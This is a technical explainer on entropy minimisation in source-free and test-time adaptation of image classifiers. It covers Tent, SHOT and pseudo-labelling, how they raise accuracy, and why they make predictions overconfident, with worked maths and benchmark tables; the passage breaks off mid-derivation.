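# Entropy minimisation in source-free adaptation: miscalibration, class collapse and failure under severe shifts

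## Adapting a trained classifier without labels or training data

Source-free adaptation techniques update a trained machine-learning classifier to work on a new kind of data when the new data are unlabelled and the original training data are unavailable. Many of these techniques use entropy minimisation, which adjusts the classifier to make its predictions on the new data more confident. This often improves accuracy, but the classifier's confidence tends to exceed its accuracy, and after a severe change in the data it can give almost every input the same label.

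The standard example is checking whether breast cancer has spread, which pathologists do by examining thin, stained slices of lymph node, now often as digital scans. For *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets about changes between training and use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues cut scans from five Dutch hospitals into about 450,000 small patches. They trained a neural network on patches from three of the hospitals to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The network was right on 93.2% of other patches from the same slides, but on only 70.3% of patches from a fifth hospital, chosen because its slides looked most unlike the rest. Guessing would score 50%. Both results are averages over ten training runs, which differed widely at the fifth hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the experiment and found a similar drop, from 96.6% at the training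 hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

Most of the trouble with the fifth hospital's slides seems to come from their mismatch with the training data, rather than from the slides being harder to read. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Scanners may account for part of the mismatch. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), who documented the underlying slides in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, report that slides from three of the hospitals were scanned with one model of scanner, while the other two centres each used a different make. Koh and colleagues put more weight on staining. Colour histograms in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) suggest how staining causes errors. Within the training hospitals, tumour and normal patches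 differ in average colour, so a network can learn a simple colour threshold that becomes unreliable with another laboratory's stain.

Larger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, tested networks pretrained on very large collections of tissue images. Even the best lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained by many different hospitals, while a conventional network's average accuracy across tumour types fell from 82% to 47%. Not every change of equipment reduces performance, however. The tumour-outlining model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images across multiple cancer types* scored between 82.9% and 84.6% for overlap with the true outlines on all five scanners tested.

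The obvious remedy is to label some slides from the new hospital and retrain. Chai and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance for several models by adding 121 slides from outside laboratories. But labelling takes experts' time, and this kind of retraining also requires the original data, which may be too large to move (the 1,399 Dutch slides fill almost three terabytes). Privacy rules may also forbid sharing the data, as *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) points out. Sometimes the owner will distribute a model but keeps the data for profit.

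### Source-free adaptation and its neighbours

The source model is the classifier before adaptation, and the source data are the labelled examples it was trained on. The target data are the new, unlabelled examples. Source-free adaptation starts from the source model and the target data and aims to produce a model that predicts the target labels well. Some methods also use a few summary statistics that the developers saved from the source data before shipping the model, but no method may use the source examples themselves.

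Adaptation can happen offline or online. In the offline form, as Liang, He and Tan (2023) describe it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, the method has the whole target set from the start and can pass over it many times before making its final predictions. A hospital with an archive of unlabelled slides could do this. In the online form, test-time adaptation, the data arrives as a stream of small batches. The method processes each batch once and must make predictions as it goes, and whatever it learned from earlier batches, good or bad, carries over to the next. Liang and colleagues call both forms test-time adaptation, whereas Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, and Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, reserve the name for the online form, as this paragraph does.

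Several older approaches tackle the same problem with more data to hand.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Labelled | Before use |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled | Before use, from both sets together |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled, often from several places | None | Only in the original training |
| Test-time training | Labelled, with an extra task in the original training | Unlabelled | In the original training, then during use |
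| Source-free adaptation, offline | None | Unlabelled, the whole set | Before the final predictions |
| Test-time adaptation | None | Unlabelled, batch by batch | During use |

The most closely related approach is domain adaptation, which typically compares source and target data directly and trains the network until its internal representations of the two are statistically similar, while the source labels keep it accurate. Without the source data, neither the comparison nor the labels are available. Test-time training avoids this problem by also training the original model on a side task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far an image is rotated. Training on that task can then continue on target data, but the method only helps someone who controls the original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) wanted a procedure that would work on a trained model as supplied,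 and their paper, *Tent*, introduced the best-known online method.

The type of change between source and target also matters. According to Xiao and Snoek, most test-time methods address covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right label for a given input stays the same. A new scanner can cause this kind of shift, and Eastwood and colleagues call a change that comes from the recording equipment a measurement shift. In label shift, the class frequencies change. The *WILDS* patches hide label shift because Koh and colleagues balanced them so that half contain tumour. Litjens and colleagues note that in ordinary practice the vast majority of these lymph nodes are free of metastases.

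### From image to probabilities

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The classifier head, usually a single linear layer, combines the features into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

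pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where aₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Take three classes with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence, meaning the largest of the probabilities, is 0.6.

Inside the feature extractor, normalisation layers keep the numbers within a steady range. The common kind, batch normalisation, treats each channel (one of the many feature maps that a layer produces) in two steps:

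x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are statistics that the layer computes from data. During training, it computes them on each batch and stores running averages, which the trained model then uses. The scale γ and shift β are parameters that training sets by gradient descent.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the source slides, and a darker stain raises the mean to 3 on the target slides. With the stored statistics, an average target value is normalised to (3 − 2)/1 = 1 instead of 0, and every later layer receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Batch-normalisation adaptation recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation σ on the target slides, which returns the average to 0 without any training. It matches only the mean and spread of each channel, so it cannot correct every difference. Methods that go further often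 also train the scale γ and shift β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters in the networks that Wang and colleagues used. Some newer networks use group or layer normalisation, which computes statistics from each input separately. These layers have no stored averages to replace, but they still have a scale and a shift to train.

### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. For K classes it is

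H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For the probabilities above, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.307, 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.361 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which sum to about 0.90 nats. Entropy for three classes ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, or about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely.

The formula contains no label, so entropy can be computed on unlabelled target data. This is also its weakness, because a wrong prediction can have an entropy as low as a right one. Entropy can also fall while the predicted class stays the same. In the example, doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and cuts the entropy to 0.59 nats.

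### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A laboratory that sends only low-confidence slides to a second pathologist depends on good calibration, because if the model is overconfident, the second pathologist will not see some of its mistakes.

The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. To compute it, one sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

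ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. An invented set of 100 predictions shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

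The ECE is 0.104, or 10.4 percentage points. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals its average confidence (78.4%) minus its overall accuracy (68%). The two figures would differ if the model were overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another, because gaps in different bins do not cancel in the ECE. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A low ECE also does not prove that a model is useful, since a model that assigns 50% confidence to every patch and is right on half of them has an ECE of zero.

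Networks can be poorly calibrated even before adaptation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration had grown worse even as classification error fell. It recommended temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by one number, changing the confidence but not the predicted class. Choosing that number requires labelled examples, which the receiving hospital does not have.

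### The corruption benchmarks

Most experiments in this field use artificially corrupted photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of much smaller pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Each benchmark has 75 versions of its test set. Researchers train the source model on clean images, then adapt it to the corrupted ones, using their labels only to score the result. At the highest severity, the unadapted network that Wang and colleagues tested misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C and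 67.2% of CIFAR-100-C.

Synthetic corruption benchmarks are attractive because they keep the subject of each photograph the same while increasing one kind of damage in steps, so a change in accuracy has an identifiable cause. How far the results carry over to hospitals is less clear. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes need not transfer to natural ones. Nielen and colleagues argue that medical shifts are typically much subtler than these corruptions, and that rules of thumb tuned on the benchmarks do not transfer reliably.

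### Learning from low entropy

The idea of learning from unlabelled data by lowering entropy is older than source-free adaptation. It goes back to Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), who had a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same source. Their training objective, written as a quantity to minimise, was

(loss on the labelled examples) + λ × (entropy on the unlabelled examples)

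with λ setting how much the unlabelled examples count. The second term pushes the boundary between classes away from places where data are dense, because points close to a boundary have uncertain predictions. This helps only if the classes form separate clusters with sparse ground between them, and Grandvalet and Bengio said so: unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. In their artificial two-class problems, the entropy term lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, against 10.4% for a model that had every label, and it helped most where the classes overlapped least.

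They also tested a case in which the assumption was false, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. Performance did not suffer, because cross-validation on the labelled examples selected a λ close to zero, which effectively switched off the entropy term. Source-free adaptation has no labelled examples for choosing λ. Methods such as Tent (online) and SHOT (offline, with further terms) drop the labelled loss and keep the entropy term. Information from the labels then remains only in the source model's weights, some of which change during adaptation.

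## How entropy minimisation is done and why it often raises accuracy

### Tent

To set up Tent (short for test entropy), Wang and colleagues discard the means μ and standard deviations σ stored in the normalisation layers and freeze every weight except the scales γ and shifts β. Each batch then goes through the same steps:

1. Run the batch through the network. Each normalisation layer in turn computes μ and σ from the batch itself.
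2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and take the average over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to every γ and β, and move each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.

The predictions go out before the update, so what Tent learns from one batch only helps with the next. Tent can also run offline.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.00025. On the smaller datasets, they used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. They also shuffled the target images, which gives each batch a mixture of classes, but a real stream of slides may be less well mixed.

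Training so few parameters is a precaution, because large changes to the weights could destroy what the model learned from the source data. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, the result never beat the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports that on ImageNet-C, updating every weight of a standard convolutional network did help, though less than updating γ and β alone. For a vision transformer, updating everything worked best.

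All images share the same γ and β, so a step that sharpens one prediction also moves the others, and some of them switch class. If Tent could alter each prediction separately, it would raise the probability of every top class to 1 without changing any predicted class.

### The entropy gradient

To see what a step does, consider how the entropy H of one prediction responds to the logit aⱼ of class j. Raising a logit increases the probability of its own class and takes probability from the rest:

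∂pₖ/∂aⱼ = pₖ(1[k = j] − pⱼ)

where 1[k = j] is 1 if k and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of the entropy formula gives

∂H/∂aⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(log pₖ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is −H. The ones cancel, leaving

∂H/∂aⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H)

For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.898 nats, the three gradients are

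- class 1: −0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.898) = −0.232
- class 2: −0.3 × (−1.204 + 0.898) = +0.092
- class 3: −0.1 × (−2.303 + 0.898) = +0.140

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the top logit rises and the other two fall. If the logits could move freely, a step of size 1 would take them from 1.79, 1.10 and 0 to about 2.02, 1.01 and −0.14. The probabilities would become 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, and the entropy would drop to 0.81 nats. Tent can change the logits only through the shared γ and β, but the entropy gradient with respect to the logits is the same.

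Neither the entropy nor its gradient depends on the true label, so if the image belongs to class 2, the same step makes the model more confident in its wrong prediction.

A logit rises whenever its class has a probability above e^(−H), which is about 0.41 in the example. The top class is always above this threshold unless all the classes are tied, and its logit rises the most. When there are many classes and the prediction is uncertain, the threshold is low and several logits can rise together. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which derives the same formula, points out that every class receives some gradient, so a step sharpens the whole distribution rather than only widening the gap between the top two classes.

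### SHOT

SHOT (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020, *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*) divides the network differently. It freezes the classifier head and trains the entire feature extractor offline, for up to 15 passes over the target set. Liang, Hu and Feng reason that source training makes the head's predictions on source features nearly certain, so its predictions on target features would be nearly certain too if those features came to resemble the source features. The extended version, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), therefore describes low entropy as a necessary condition for a match. It is not sufficient, because the features of one class can end up in the region the head assigns to another, and a network can also reach zero entropy by putting every image in the same class.

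To discourage that last outcome, SHOT uses the information-maximisation loss:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for image i and p̄ is the average of all n predictions. The first term favours confident individual predictions, and the second favours variety across the set because it is subtracted.

If a model with three classes is certain that three images all belong to class 1, the first term is zero, the average prediction (1, 0, 0) also has zero entropy, and the loss is 0. If it is certain of a different class for each image, the first term is still zero, but the average prediction is one third for every class, with an entropy of 1.10 nats, so the loss is −1.10. With entropy minimisation alone, the loss would be 0 in both cases. The second term lowers the loss most when the model predicts all classes equally often, which may be wrong for the target data. The extended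 version drops this term when some source classes are known to be missing.

SHOT then adds pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the training treats as true labels. Guesses taken straight from the classifier would carry over its errors, so SHOT works them out from the layout of the target features. For each class k it computes a centroid, the average of all the target features weighted by the predicted probability of that class:

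cₖ = Σᵢ pᵢₖ gᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢₖ

where gᵢ is the feature list of image i. Each image takes the class of its nearest centroid, with closeness measured by the angle between feature lists. SHOT recomputes the centroids from these labels, reassigns the images once more, and repeats the whole procedure for each pass over the data. An image that the classifier gets wrong can thus receive the right pseudo-label if its features lie among those of its own class. The complete loss is the information-maximisation loss plus a weight, 0.3 in most experiments, times the average of −log p for the pseudo-labelled class.

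Liang, Hu and Feng measured each part's contribution on three object-recognition datasets. Office has 31 classes and Office-Home has 65, with images in several styles or from several cameras. VisDA-C has 12 classes, and the model adapts from computer renderings to photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unadapted | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy term alone | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
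| Both information-maximisation terms | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Both terms and centroid pseudo-labels | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, lowering entropy alone left the model less accurate than before adaptation, while adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 15 points. The centroid labels added between 1.3 and 2.5 points. These gains also required some preparation by the developer, since SHOT's source models were trained with softened labels and had a specially normalised head.

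### How pseudo-labelling relates to entropy minimisation

Plain pseudo-labelling takes the model's top class as the label. Rusak and colleagues treat it and entropy minimisation as members of one family, in which a teacher network supplies the targets and a student network learns from them:

- hard pseudo-labelling: −log pˢᵢ, where i is the teacher's top class
- soft pseudo-labelling: −Σⱼ pᵗⱼ log pˢⱼ
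- entropy minimisation: −Σⱼ pˢⱼ log pˢⱼ

Entropy minimisation is soft pseudo-labelling in which the teacher and the student are the same network and the gradient flows through both. If the teacher is instead a fixed copy of the student, the gradient of the soft loss on each logit is pˢⱼ − pᵗⱼ, where pˢ and pᵗ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. This gradient is zero at the start, so the student learns nothing until something makes the two differ.

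Hard pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation both push the top logit up, but the strength of the push depends on the model's confidence in a different way for each. With a hard pseudo-label, the size of the gradient on the top logit is 1 minus the probability of the top class.

| Probabilities | Upward push from entropy | Upward push from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
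| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Hard pseudo-labelling has the strongest effect on images with the least confident predictions, which is one reason to exclude them with a confidence threshold. Entropy minimisation has almost no effect on these images and acts most on predictions that already favour one class. Its effect also fades more slowly than that of pseudo-labelling as a prediction approaches certainty.

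Entropy minimisation has usually done better than plain pseudo-labelling. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 37.3% for Tent and 41.2% for pseudo-labelling with a tuned threshold. Rusak and colleagues narrowed the difference by changing the pseudo-labelling loss to (1 − pᵢ^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of wrong labels. This robust version beat entropy minimisation by about one point on ImageNet-C and lost by a similar amount on small datasets. It worked best without a threshold.

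### Evidence that accuracy rises

When Wang and colleagues introduced Tent in 2020, it had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, averaged over corruptions and severities. Batch-normalisation adaptation alone had 49.9%, and the best method for training a robust model in advance had 50.2%. Those figures are for online use, and offline adaptation lowered Tent's error to 42.3%.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, μ and σ, rather than from minimising entropy. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, recomputing them cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy steps then cut it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error fell from 67.2% to 42.6% and then to 37.3%. Evaluations of entropy minimisation should therefore use batch-normalisation adaptation as the baseline, not the unadapted model.

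The improvement extends to target images the model was not adapted on. When Wang and colleagues adapted the model on one set of target images and tested it on another of the same size, the error was within 0.1 points of the error from adapting on the test images themselves.

Rusak and colleagues extended the evidence to larger and more robust models. They report the mean corruption error, which is a model's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an early network, and averaged across corruptions.

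| Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (%) | Unadapted | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained on heavily altered images | 53.6 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, pretrained on 300 million images | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

Batch-normalisation adaptation had no effect on ResNeXt-101 (51.8%), so that model's whole gain came from the gradient steps. Adaptation also helped on the tumour patches from *WILDS*, but it failed on two other *WILDS* tasks whose target data mix many sources.

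These results depend on tuning and on the type of network. Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of passes using labelled data from four held-out corruption types. They describe both choices as crucial, and accuracy broke down for both methods with too many passes. The same settings also worked on artistic renderings and difficult natural photographs, so a user might reuse them, but there is no direct way to check them without target labels. Models with group normalisation gained little. A small one improved by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, and entropy minimisation made a large pretrained one 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-C.

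Wang and colleagues themselves reported that Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. These test sets were built by repeating the original datasets' collection procedures, and their images look ordinary, but models make more errors on them than on the original test sets. They also found that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) was adapted to photographed house numbers (SVHN).

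### Are confident predictions the reason?

The original argument for entropy minimisation depends on confident predictions being right more often. Wang and colleagues showed on CIFAR-100-C that error rates rise with entropy, and that heavier corruption raises both entropy and loss. If confident predictions are right more often, they can be used in place of labels, and training on them should help the model with inputs it is less sure about.

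The premise compares different images at a given moment, so it does not imply that lowering the entropy of the prediction for one image makes that prediction more accurate. Wang and colleagues also compared the change in entropy with the change in loss over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Entropy and loss both fell for most combinations, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

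In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested the premise by adapting a model only on images it had misclassified. They took ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 of 5 and split them into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. They then removed every image that the source model had classified correctly from the adaptation set, which was 45% of the data, and ran Tent on the rest for up to 1,000 steps. The model had been more confident on the removed images. Their entropy averaged 1.85 nats, against 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images must have averaged about 3.65.

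Accuracy on the untouched set still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when no images were removed. Removing every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses still left a gain of 7.88 points. Removing images by low entropy instead of by correctness gave similar results.

In the first test, the strongest upward push went to a wrong class on every image. Part of the gain could come from true classes in second or third place, since at an entropy of 3.65 nats any class with a probability above about 3% rises. That explanation hardly works for images whose true class was outside the top ten. It seems more likely that the benefit comes through the shared parameters, and that correct guesses on individual images help but are not essential. Methods that discard high-entropy images because their predictions are unreliable may need another justification.

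### Two phases

Press and colleagues looked for an explanation in the feature space. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each dataset in three collections of corrupted ImageNet images. Accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell. They call the period before the peak the first phase and the period after it the second phase. To keep the analysis manageable, they used only images from 16 broad classes, about a fifth of the total. They sorted the features into 16 clusters with a standard algorithm and tracked two measurements.

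The Silhouette score compares how close each point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. A high score means the clusters are compact and well separated. The shift distance measures how far the clusters are from the original positions of the source classes. Press and colleagues paired each cluster centre with the average feature of one class of clean ImageNet images, using the pairing with the smallest total distance, and then averaged the distances between the pairs.

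The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases. In the first phase, datasets with larger rises tended to gain more accuracy (correlation 0.70), while the shift distance barely changed and sometimes shrank. In the second phase, the shift distance grew markedly, and datasets where it grew more tended to lose more accuracy (correlation −0.79).

On this account, entropy minimisation gathers the target features into tighter groups throughout adaptation. At first the groups stay near the source classes, where the frozen head can label them correctly. Later they drift away, and the head labels them badly even though they are just as compact. This would also explain the result of the exclusion test, because a misclassified image can still help the network group related features.

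Press and colleagues liken entropy minimisation to expectation-maximisation, a classical clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and adjusting the clusters to fit their points. Tent's forward pass assigns the points and its gradient step adjusts the clusters. Unlike ordinary clustering, however, Tent moves the data points themselves, and nothing anchors them to their starting positions. In a toy simulation with movable points, the points settled into the correct groups when the cluster centres started in the right places. When the centres started slightly off, the grouping looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes.

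Press and colleagues defined the phases by whether accuracy rose or fell, so their data could not have contradicted the existence of a good phase and a bad one. The behaviour of the two measurements within each phase is informative, but that evidence is correlational. The second phase also does not always occur. They cite earlier work in which Tent lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images.

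This also seems to conflict somewhat with what Wang and colleagues saw. In their plots of CIFAR-100-C features under Gaussian noise, batch-normalisation adaptation moved the features closer to those of clean images, while Tent moved them further away, towards the features of a model trained on the target labels. Both observations may be right, because the two studies used different datasets, and one measured the features of individual channels while the other measured the distance between cluster centres and class averages. But staying close to the source features is probably not the whole reason for the early gains.

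It is hard to tell when accuracy will peak during adaptation, because the number of steps before it starts to fall varies between datasets. The shift distance would give a warning, but computing it requires the source data.

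## Why the adapted model's confidence stops matching its accuracy

Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. When Eastwood and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network to the spatter corruption of CIFAR-100-C, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 72.9%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) tripled, from 6.7% to 20.0%. This is largely due to how entropy is defined and has little to do with the particular network or data.

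### Entropy as an expected loss

Ordinary training on labels minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. Take a large group of images that all receive the same probabilities pₖ, and let fₖ be the share of the group that really belongs to class k. The average loss over the group is

−Σₖ fₖ log pₖ

Computing this loss requires the shares fₖ, and therefore labels. If the model's probabilities were correct, each fₖ would equal pₖ and the loss would be −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, the Shannon entropy, which can be computed without labels.

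When the probabilities match the shares, entropy equals the actual loss, so it is a natural substitute when there are no labels. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues searched a wide class of functions for the best adaptation loss and found one very similar to entropy, computed on rescaled logits. This result gives some independent support for using entropy.

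Lowering the entropy need not lower the labelled loss, even if the two start out equal. With labels, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − fⱼ, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and fⱼ is the share of images with that prediction that belong to the class. This gradient is zero when the probabilities match the shares, so labelled training can settle at calibrated predictions. The entropy gradient does not depend on fⱼ. If the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, minimising entropy raises the top logit even when exactly 60% of the images belong to the top class, and it keeps doing so until the prediction is certain.

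The simplest way to lower entropy is to multiply all the logits by the same factor greater than 1. Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model starts by predicting exactly those.

| Logits multiplied by | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Actual average loss (nats) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 18 |
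| 3 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.004 | 0.37 | 1.28 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.0001 | 0.14 | 1.97 | 37 |

The predicted class is the same in every row, so accuracy stays at 60%. Entropy falls by 85% while the actual loss more than doubles. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, unless all the logits are equal, scaling them up always lowers the entropy and raises the top confidence without changing the order of the classes.

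Tent can enlarge the logits only indirectly, by using the scales γ and shifts β to enlarge the features. The frozen classifier head is linear, so larger features generally give larger logits, which can lower entropy. An update can also lower entropy usefully, by moving an image's features into a clearer group. The entropy value alone does not show which has happened.

The diversity term in SHOT's information-maximisation loss does not prevent overconfidence, because it depends only on the average prediction. With K classes, the loss reaches its minimum, −log K, when the model is certain about every image and predicts all classes equally often, regardless of how many predictions are wrong. Pseudo-labelling also keeps raising the top logit until the model is certain.

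### The limit on calibration error

As entropy approaches zero, every confidence approaches 1 and all the predictions end up in the highest confidence bin. The sum in the ECE then has a single term:

ECE → |accuracy − 1| = 1 − accuracy

A model that is right on 62% of images would have an ECE of 38%.

Eastwood and colleagues' results on the CIFAR benchmarks show how close real methods come to this limit. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and adapted it separately to each of 19 corruptions (the standard 15 plus four more), with 150 passes over each target set. They repeated everything five times and chose the learning rates using labelled target images. SHOT-IM is SHOT's information-maximisation loss without the pseudo-labels.

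| Average over corruptions (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 100 − accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | 100 − accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.8 | 42.2 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 63.6 | 19.4 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 80.4 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 56.6 | 43.4 | 12.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 82.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 62.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| SHOT-IM | 85.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 32.9 |
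| Tent | 86.6 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 25.7 |

Pseudo-labelling and SHOT-IM are within 0.2 points of the limit on both benchmarks. Tent nearly reaches it on CIFAR-10-C but is about 8 points below it on CIFAR-100-C. If the models are overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 99.8% for pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-100-C and 91.7% for Tent. A likely reason is that Tent trains only γ and β, which gives it less freedom to sharpen predictions across 100 classes.

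Confidence is of little practical use once it is close to 1 for nearly every prediction. The pseudo-labelled CIFAR-100-C model is wrong on more than a third of the images, and almost all of its wrong answers have confidence close to 1. Referring predictions below 90% confidence to a human would catch hardly any of these errors. With confidence this high, ECE is close to the error rate, so it is highest where accuracy is lowest. On the most severe of Eastwood and colleagues' character-recognition shifts, pseudo-labelling had an ECE of 97.2%.

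The amount of adaptation matters too. When Eastwood and colleagues allowed only one pass over the data, Tent's ECE on CIFAR-100-C was 14.3%, compared with 10.0% for batch-normalisation adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's ECE was 11.5%, slightly lower than the 12.1% for batch-normalisation adaptation. They tuned the learning rate separately for the one-pass tests and averaged those results over the pass, so these results differ from those in the table above in more than the number of passes.

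*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration error while Tent adapted a model to a single stream of CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily as the updates continued, and the final model had three times as much as the initial one. The paper also found that calibration fluctuates when the corruption changes, even in a model that is not updated. The corruption stayed the same throughout the Tent experiment, so a change in the data cannot explain the increase.

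The size of the effect varies considerably between set-ups. For the same corruption, Eastwood and colleagues measured an ECE of 18.0% after offline Tent and 18.5% with normalisation alone. Accuracy had risen by 12 points, enough to offset the extra confidence.

### When calibration improves

On CIFAR-10-C, batch-normalisation adaptation, which involves no entropy minimisation, lowered the ECE from the unadapted model's 28.2% to 11.2%. Tent adds entropy minimisation to this, and its ECE was 1.6 points higher, at 12.8%. Comparing Tent only with the unadapted model would wrongly suggest that entropy minimisation improves calibration.

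It helps to separate the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so

change in ECE = change in confidence − change in accuracy

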